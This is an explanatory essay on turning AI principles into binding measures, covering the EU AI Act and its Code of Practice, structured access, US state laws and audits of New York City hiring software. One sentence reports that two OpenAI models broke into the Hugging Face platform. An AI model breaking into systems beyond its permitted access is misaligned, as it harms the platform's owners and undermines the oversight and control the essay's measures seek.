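# From AI principles to implemented measures, and the place of structured access

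## What do AI principles say, and why were they not enough?

AI principles are general statements of what artificial intelligence should respect or achieve, such as fairness, privacy or safety. Governments, companies, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups wrote most of them between about 2016 and 2021. Principles leave open who must do what to reach these aims, whereas a governance instrument assigns a specific task to a specific party. For example, a law may require a developer to test a model before selling it, and a technical control may stop some users from using some of a model's functions.

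Lawyers also separate hard law, which courts or regulators enforce, from soft law, which they do not. Nearly all AI principles are soft law. So are voluntary commitments, although some are specific enough to count as governance instruments. For example, a company policy that requires a named team to run a named test assigns a task, even if no court enforces it.

Much of the later work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers' software send requests to the model through an interface, or API. Withholding the weights makes structured access possible, in which people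 use the model through a controlled interaction without receiving the weights they would need to copy or alter it.

### The documents and what they had in common

In early 2018, Harvard researcher Jessica Fjeld felt she was "hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day", she recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). Many of those early sets came from companies and campaigners. Public bodies later published texts with more political weight.

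The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The experts chose four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a result). They then listed seven requirements, including human oversight and privacy, to help put the principles into practice.

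The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) a month later and describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. In May 2024 the OECD revised the text with generative AI in mind. The new version covers disinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and calls for ways to override, repair or switch off a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted their own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, which extended the effort well beyond the rich countries.

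The OECD's safety principle is typical of AI principles. Under it, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" and should not pose "unreasonable" risks. It does not specify who tests the system, what threshold applies, or who decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

Two surveys catalogued AI principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while no African or South American country had a document of its own. Thirteen did not specify an audience. The researchers sorted the contents into eleven principles. None appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half, but the drafters diverged on each of those five.

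| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Where the drafters diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, use of data, limitations, even investments in AI |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether the point is to remove bias, to include more people, or to let people challenge decisions |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Whether to avoid harm at all costs or to weigh it against benefits |
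| Responsibility | 60 | Who answers for an AI system: developers, designers, institutions, the industry, or the AI itself |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical design, on research and awareness, or on regulation |

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and identified eight themes. Five of them (privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency, and fairness) closely match the five in the table. The other three are human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Both teams read many of the same texts, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

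### The same words with different meanings

Some of the divergence reflected the writers' interests. Jobin and colleagues found that audits were supported mainly by data protection offices and non-profit groups, whereas technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Companies also wrote much more readily about bias and fairness than about discrimination, the word that tends to have legal consequences. Some recommendations also conflicted with each other. Larger and more diverse datasets may help to remove bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

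Simple arithmetic shows the problem with the principle of fairness. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. Group A has 100 people, of whom 50 will reoffend, and group B has 100, of whom 20 will. The software flags 50 people in A and 20 in B, and 60% of those flagged in each group go on to reoffend. A flagged person is therefore equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to, which is one reasonable idea of fairness.

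Among people who would not reoffend, the software wrongly flags 20 out of 50 (40%) in group A and 8 out of 80 (10%) in group B. People who think everyone who would not reoffend should face the same risk of a false flag will call this unfair. The court could require equal risks while keeping the meaning of a flag unchanged, but with these numbers the software would then have to catch reoffenders in group B at four times the rate in group A, which also looks unfair. Without perfect prediction, the software cannot meet all of these standards of fairness, and a company that has promised "fairness" has not yet said which one it means.

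### The comparison with medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the fullest case against relying on principles. AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). Those principles do have influence in medicine, so Mittelstadt asks what medicine has that AI development lacks.

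First, medicine has a common aim. Doctors are supposed to serve the patient's health, and the law backs this with fiduciary duties, which are duties to act in another person's interest. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. The engineers who build a credit-scoring system, the bank that buys it and the person who wants the loan may all want different things, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Ethical decisions then become a contest between interests. Mittelstadt acknowledged that hospitals and drug companies also need money, but answered that strict regulation keeps them from putting it ahead of patients. That seems right, but it attributes much of medicine's advantage to regulation rather than shared aims.

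Medicine also has a long professional history, much of it painful. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, took a paternalistic view of the doctor's duties, and respect for patients' autonomy grew only later. Atrocities in Nazi Germany led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study and other American research led to the Belmont Report in the 1970s. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good practitioner does. They also get poorer feedback. A surgeon usually sees the result of a mistake, but an engineer may never learn whom a model harmed, and a large team can rarely trace the harm to one person's decision.

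Medicine also has methods for turning a principle into a decision on the ward, through ethics committees, licensing boards, hospital policies and earlier cases. Mittelstadt described how high-level principles are turned into mid-level norms and then into low-level requirements. Each stage needs a new value judgement, so even universal support for a principle does not justify a particular requirement derived from it. This is probably the most important step in his argument. The 84 documents agreed on high-level principles, where agreement settles the least about specific requirements.

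In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues complained that the debate had concentrated on the "what" of AI ethics and neglected the "how". They reviewed 425 sources in search of tools that developers could use, and arranged the tools on a grid of five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after release. The tools were concentrated among statistical techniques for explaining a system's output during testing, and very few were for deployment. The vast majority offered developers little help in using them, and even those with open-source code often had thin documentation.

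The popular explanation tools can also hide the real reason for a decision. In an example from Morley and colleagues, a lender's system rejects a mortgage applicant because of her gender, but the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with a much higher income, which may well be true. Morley and colleagues acknowledged that their review probably missed tools that companies had built for internal use, so large firms may have been better equipped than the grid suggests.

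Mittelstadt's last point was that software engineers are less accountable than doctors. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise. Most software engineers need no licence, so their professional bodies can at most expel them, and an expelled engineer can keep working. He cited a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Among other measures, he proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police.

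### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) directly tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing. The ACM presents its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), learned that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most adapted from dilemmas programmers had posted online, and for each chose one of two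 actions or answered "unsure".

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. One scenario let developers finish a job at home by copying data to a personal hard drive. Among professionals, 84% of those with the code and 84% of those without it chose to stay late at work instead. Another scenario involved writing software that evades a test, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Of the 49 professionals with the code, 21 said they would write the software, as did 21 of the 56 without it.

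The participants in this experiment reported what they would do in an imaginary job, and nobody observed developers at work. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) therefore overstates the result when it cites the experiment and concludes that developers "did not alter their established ways of working". The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured the code's effect beyond that of a general reminder, which is smaller than its effect compared with no reminder at all.

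The groups were also small. With about fifty professionals in each, a standard power calculation suggests that the code would have had to change the answers of roughly a quarter of them for the study to detect the effect reliably. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, both students and professionals picked one of the two answers about 12 percentage points more often with the code than without it. That could be chance, or a modest real effect that a study of this size cannot confirm. Participants also read the code only once, so we can't learn much from the study about the effects of years of training, or of a code that an employer enforces.

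Students who mentioned the Dieselgate scandal afterwards did answer differently. None of these 19 had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that knowing about the scandal affected their answers. McNamara and colleagues suggested that notorious cases might influence developers where codes do not. The history of medical ethics gives this idea some support, since its codes were written after atrocities.

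### The charge of ethics washing

Munn went further than Mittelstadt and called AI principles useless. He thought them meaningless, because their terms can be interpreted in almost any way; isolated, because the industry and the universities that supply it largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. Companies can therefore appear ethical without being so, and use that appearance to hold off regulation. Critics call this "ethics washing", after the greenwashing of polluting firms. Munn's example was an advisory council that Google announced in 2019. The council would have reviewed Google's AI projects but had no power to veto them.

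Morley and colleagues used a related term, "ethics shopping", for picking whichever principles justify what a company already does. Munn doubted that companies need to be so selective, since they can take a word like "justice" from any list and define it to fit their product.

The claim that principles help a developer's reputation is plausible. A developer gives up nothing by signing a code that nobody enforces, as Mittelstadt also observed, and may well gain some trust. The claim that principles hold off regulation fits the European record less well, since the EU went from expert guidelines in 2019 to a binding AI Act in 2024. The law might have come sooner without the guidelines, but there is no way to check. Munn's most severe claim, that principles take money and people away from more useful work, can't be checked either, because it depends on what those people would otherwise have been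 doing.

His alternatives also depart less from principles than they seem to. One of them was a narrower focus on accuracy and auditing, but an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Someone checking the court software described above has to decide which idea of fairness to apply, a question the principles raised but did not answer. Guidelines also cannot enforce themselves, which is a reason to back them with a law or a contract.

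### What later laws took from the principles

*Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's article about the 2024 revision of its AI principles, concedes that the principles alone "cannot shape trustworthy AI". It defends them on the grounds that a non-binding text lets very different governments sign up and adapt it to their own circumstances. By then 47 jurisdictions had signed up, including the European Union. The OECD is judging its own work here, and the number of signatories is little evidence of anyone's conduct. But the principles did give lawmakers a shared vocabulary, and at least one statute contains wording that can be traced to them.

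That case is the definition of an AI system. A law on AI has to define AI because companies have no obligations under it for products outside the definition. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to human-defined objectives, and the EU at first aligned its draft AI Act with that version, according to Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*. On 8 November 2023 the OECD dropped that reference, since systems can learn new objectives, and made clear that the definition covers generative AI, which produces "content". Two days later the IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) relayed a report that the new wording would inform the EU's law.

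The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Both describe a "machine-based system" which infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The one visible change concerns autonomy and the ability to adapt after deployment. The OECD mentions in a separate sentence that systems differ in both, while the EU's drafters moved them into the definition itself. According to *Recital 12*, part of the Act's preamble, the drafters stayed close to existing wording because they wanted legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance.

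So a phrase from a non-binding text now helps determine which companies face fines, some as high as 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The definition attracted much debate and lobbying on its way through the legislature, and the Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found that it still left many questions unanswered, even with the Commission's guidelines.

The example only partly supports the defenders of principles. A definition of AI was among the easier things to borrow, because it does not require anyone to be fair or careful. The EU and the OECD may also have influenced each other. The OECD wrote of a "window of opportunity" to revise its definition in 2023, when the EU was in the last months of negotiating its Act. The EU's lawmakers gained wording that the OECD's member governments had already accepted, but they still had to write the duties, decide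 who owed them and set the penalties.

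## How is a principle turned into a measure that binds someone?

To turn a principle such as "prevent harm" into a working measure, drafters have to name the harm, name the party responsible for preventing it, and set a trigger, which is the point at which the duty begins. They also have to prescribe an action, require evidence of it, have someone check the evidence, and attach a consequence for failure. Drafters rarely take these seven steps in order, and some measures are useful even with a step missing, but each missing step gives a company a different way to avoid the duty.

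### What fails when a step is missing

Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from helping criminals attack power grids. If it only asks for "safe" models, each company can decide what safety means. If it names the harm but no responsible party, the model's developer, the firm that builds a security tool on it and the customer who runs the tool can each leave the precautions to the others. If it sets no trigger for when the rule applies, the rule either covers every small chatbot or takes effect only when a company decides its own model is dangerous enough.

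A rule that requires only a vague action is not much better than one that requires none. The AI Act at first required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed this in July 2026. Companies now have to "take measures to support" AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level, so a single online course might be enough.

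If the government requires no evidence, it will learn about a failure only when the grid goes down. If nobody checks the evidence, a careless company's report looks much like a careful one's. And without a consequence, a company can accept every criticism and change nothing, as Google could have done with criticism from its advisory council, which had no veto.

The EU had this kind of trouble with its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. The AI Act named the harms, the responsible companies, their duties and the fines. But the technical standards that companies would have used to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would have checked the companies. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight member states had notified the European Commission, the EU's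 executive, of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The Omnibus postponed the rules, and lawmakers cited both delays as reasons.

### The harm, the company and the trigger

The Commission's experts chose prevention of harm as one of their four principles in 2019. The EU has since made this principle more specific for the most capable general-purpose models in three layers: the AI Act, a Code of Practice, and a safety framework that each company writes for itself.

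Article 55 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, narrows the harm to "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. It may concern public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code is more specific and names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

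The model's provider, usually the company that developed it, is responsible. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

The provider of such a model has four duties under Article 55:

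- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its hardware with "an adequate level" of cybersecurity

These duties bind providers, but providers could interpret "adequate" in many ways. The Act therefore lets them rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until the EU publishes a formal standard.

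The Commission published that Code in July 2025. According to the Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter is relevant only to the "small number" that provide the most advanced ones. Nine independent experts wrote the safety chapter, which sets out ten commitments, each with more detailed measures (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) credited the Code with turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. The Code's procedures and deadlines are concrete, but each company decides what level of capability counts as too dangerous.

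### What a frontier safety framework contains

Companies record that decision in a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under the Code, the framework must contain:

- the points during development at which the company will run extra, lighter tests
- a set of risk tiers for each main systemic risk, and an argument that the company's way of using them keeps the risk acceptable
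- the safeguards that the company would need at each tier
- an estimate of when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier
- any process by which governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead
- the people or teams responsible for each part of the work
- the procedure for updating the framework

The company must define the tiers by what a model can do and make them measurable, and at least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it, and reassesses the framework at least once a year.

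Some developers had frameworks before the Code existed. In November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code with companies' own policies and listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model.

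METR (2025), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has published a template for a framework that would comply with the Code. It includes a sample cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication on its own. METR points out that the Code does not prescribe this wording and that developers can change it. Two companies can therefore sign the Code and set different thresholds.

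Before release, the company compares its test results with its tiers. It has to leave a safety margin, since the tests may have underestimated the model and users may find ways round the safeguards. If the company judges the risk acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the risk again.

### Vetted users as a named safeguard

Suppose a developer's new model crosses its cyber threshold. The Code lists eight examples of safety mitigations. The developer could clean the training data, filter the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse some requests, or give other people tools to defend themselves. The list also includes quantitative safety guarantees, techniques for making groups of AI agents safer, and other new methods.

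The remaining example is "staging the access to the model". Samwald and colleagues gave three ways to do this:

- "limiting API access to vetted users"
- "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", which means watching what happens once the model is on the market
- "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" (the parameters are the weights)

The chapter does not use the term, but this is structured access.

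The drafters joined the three options with "and/or" and presented the whole list as examples, so a signatory may use all of them, one or none. But it must put "appropriate" safeguards in place that can withstand attempts to defeat them. The list doesn't specify who counts as a vetted user, who does the vetting, or what the monitoring would have to show before the signatory lets more people in. The word "initially" also allows the signatory to release the weights later, after which it could no longer choose the users.

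Restricted access also appears, with more force, in the rule on whether to proceed. If the risks are not acceptable, a signatory must keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". So the developer in our example may not release the model to everyone while the risks of doing so are unacceptable. It may open the model to a few hundred security professionals if it can justify the claim that this makes the risk acceptable.

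### The report, the check and the fine

The justification goes into a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, and report its test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report every six months. The public may get only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

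Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The AI Office still depends on the company to report the incident. According to 高, the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei complained in 2026 that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

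Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model to test it, and require safeguards. It can also fine the provider or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the European Commission, "technical compliance dialogues" with companies remain the first choice, and the formal powers are for when dialogue is not enough.

Checking requires staff, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's at 36. A year earlier, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs had supported a call for 100 people in the AI Safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole, in a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the gap is wide.

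The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. The infringement must be intentional or negligent.

The fine is for infringing the Act, and departing from the Code is not automatically an infringement. A provider may decline to sign the Code and show compliance in another adequate way. Signing gives no immunity either, since under the Code's own objectives adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Omnibus reinforced this by removing the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, and its preamble describes them as having "limited legal effect". The Commission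 now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

If our developer skipped the vetting and gave everyone access, the AI Office could not fine it for that alone. The Office would have to show that the developer had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. The Code would still matter in making that case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice", and a company that did less would have to explain why.

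### Four other kinds of instrument

We can use the same seven steps to compare measures that look very different. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier models. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they automate decisions about people.

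| Step | SB 53 and RAISE Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Canada's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Harm to people, organisations or ecosystems | Risks that the organisation identifies | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment |
| Responsible party | Large frontier developers | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Any organisation that chooses to use it | The federal department |
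| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ training operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | None | None; the organisation decides which activities to cover | A plan to automate all or part of an administrative decision |
| Action | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Govern, map, measure and manage risks | Run an AI management system | Answer the questions and meet the requirements for the resulting level |
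| Evidence | The framework, reports on new models, incident reports | None required | Internal records | Published results |
| Check | State authorities | None | An outside auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate | Peer review at higher levels; senior officials |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in New York up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | None of its own | No certificate, or loss of it | Administrative measures inside government |

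The two state laws come closest to the EU's approach. SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not. This makes a company's own policy enforceable by the state. However, the law does not set the level at which a capability becomes too dangerous, so a company can limit its obligations by committing to little in its framework.

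California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York, which amended its law to bring it close to California's, allows 72 hours. The penalties are much smaller than the EU's. For a company with revenue of €500 million, the maximum is $1 million per violation in California and €15 million in the EU. The gap is wider for larger companies because only the EU's maximum rises with revenue.

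NIST published its framework in January 2023. Organisations that follow it assign responsibility for AI risks (govern), work out where a system could do harm (map), test for that harm (measure) and act on the results (manage). The framework has no trigger, required evidence or penalty, so it is soft law as defined here, though its advice is unusually detailed. Laws can give it some force. In Texas, for example, a company that finds through an internal review that it has violated the state's AI law can use substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI profile as part of its defence.

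Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, an organisation sets an AI policy, assesses its risks and the effects of its systems, chooses controls and audits itself. An outside body can then certify the way the organisation manages AI, but the certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. A company with a high tolerance for risk could in principle earn one by managing and documenting those risks carefully. The main pressure to get certified comes from customers, who can make a certificate a condition of a contract.

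In Canada's assessment, a risk score determines which requirements apply. A department answers questions about the decision, the data and the people affected, and the score is calculated as a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25% means impact level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

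A second set of questions covers precautions, such as consultation and checks on data quality. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points there, the tool takes 15% off the system's risk score. For example, a system for handling benefit claims that scores 55% would drop from level III to level II, which starts below 50%, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. A department can therefore avoid one precaution by taking others, even if they don't protect against the same mistakes. The score also relies on the department's own answers, but anyone can read the published result and challenge it more easily than an assurance that a system is "fair".

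### What is in force in December 2026

In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Omnibus did not change Article 55. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law now bans nine practices, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

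Rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI or looking at deepfakes began to apply in August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

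In the United States, SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. The order did not itself suspend SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Executive Order 14409, on models with strong cyber capabilities, is a separate federal measure.

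The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 remain voluntary. Canada's assessment has been compulsory for federal departments since 2020, but it does not bind private companies.

### Detailed rules and broad duties

People who write these measures must decide how detailed to make them. Detailed rules are easier to check and make it clearer to companies what is required, but they quickly become outdated. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under Article 55, but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because a developer with better training methods could build one with less computation.

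Another example is the Code's description of the outside attackers, other than governments, that a company should plan for. They have the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. If AI makes hacking cheaper, the same budget will buy a much stronger attack, and the unchanged description will be out of date.

Critics also object to the burden the AI Act imposes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the Omnibus was "more cosmetic than real" and mostly gave the EU more time. She has a point about the delay, since postponing a duty does not reduce it. But lawmakers also made some substantive changes. For example, they weakened the AI literacy duty and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some products out of the high-risk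 category.

Broad duties last longer but leave the hard decisions to companies. In the Code, "appropriate" safeguards may follow best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Its glossary defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as working best. If every leading developer vetted its users with a short online form, a developer could argue that such a form was best practice. The AI Office could answer that the form does not make the risk acceptable, but it would need its own evidence to win that argument.

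The EU's compromise is to keep the broad duty in the law, which is hard to change, and the detail in a Code, which is easier to revise. That seems sensible, although revising the Code can still be slow. The first version took nine months to write, and the chairs and vice-chairs suggested reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years, which is a long time in AI, with emergency updates in rare cases. Similarly, in California, a state agency must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and developer.

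Some of the Code's rules adjust without redrafting. For example, a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since there is less reason to protect a model from theft when a better one is freely available. As open-weight models improve, the exemption covers more models. But someone still has to compare the models, and a company that wants to save money on security has a reason to understate its own model's capabilities.

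## How well have implemented measures worked so far?

An evaluation of an AI measure can establish that a document exists, that someone took the action it describes, or that harm decreased. People often confuse these findings. For example, an employer may post an audit of its hiring software and keep using the software as before. Even if the employer changes the software, the new version may be no fairer to applicants. Most of the evidence so far is about documents, some is about actions, and hardly any is about harm.

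### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusually easy to study, because anyone can look for the documents it requires. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. DCWP applies it to screening at any stage of hiring.

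The main number in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 women (30%) and 70 men (35%). The women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 35, or about 0.86. If the tool advanced only 50 women, the ratio would be about 0.71. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

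For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students search for the required documents as a job seeker might. The search took place in autumn 2023, about four months after the law took effect. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

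The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of other workers, such as warehouse or restaurant staff. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### Why a missing notice proves so little

The study does not show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that ranks candidates purely by a software score therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives its score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion may not.

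The employer decides which description fits, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. Wright and colleagues listed seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing:

- the employer does not use such a tool
- it uses one but has never heard of the law
- it has decided that its tool is outside the law
- it is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one
- it has an audit but prefers not to publish it
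- it sends its notices by email or post
- it has put the documents somewhere hard to find

Wright and colleagues found audits for only 18 of the 391 employers. Some of the others were acting legally and some were breaking the law, but outsiders cannot tell which, a problem the researchers called "null compliance". If only 20 of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, 18 audits would mean that 90% of them had complied with the audit rule. If 300 did, the figure would be 6%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many did. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

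Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case under federal law, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, so the published audits may well be skewed toward favorable results.

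### What the audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure from Wright and colleagues, who counted individual ratios. An audit with 20 ratios, only one of them below 0.8, counts toward the 53% even though 95% of its ratios are at or above that threshold.

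Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the calculation. In the example above, suppose another 50 women had applied without stating their sex. If the tool rejected all 50, counting them would lower the women's selection rate from 30% to 24% and their impact ratio from 0.86 to 0.69. If it advanced all 50, counting them would raise the ratio to about 1.26.

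Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that this case is unlikely because it assigns all the missing applicants to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still too high for readers to take a good published ratio at face value.

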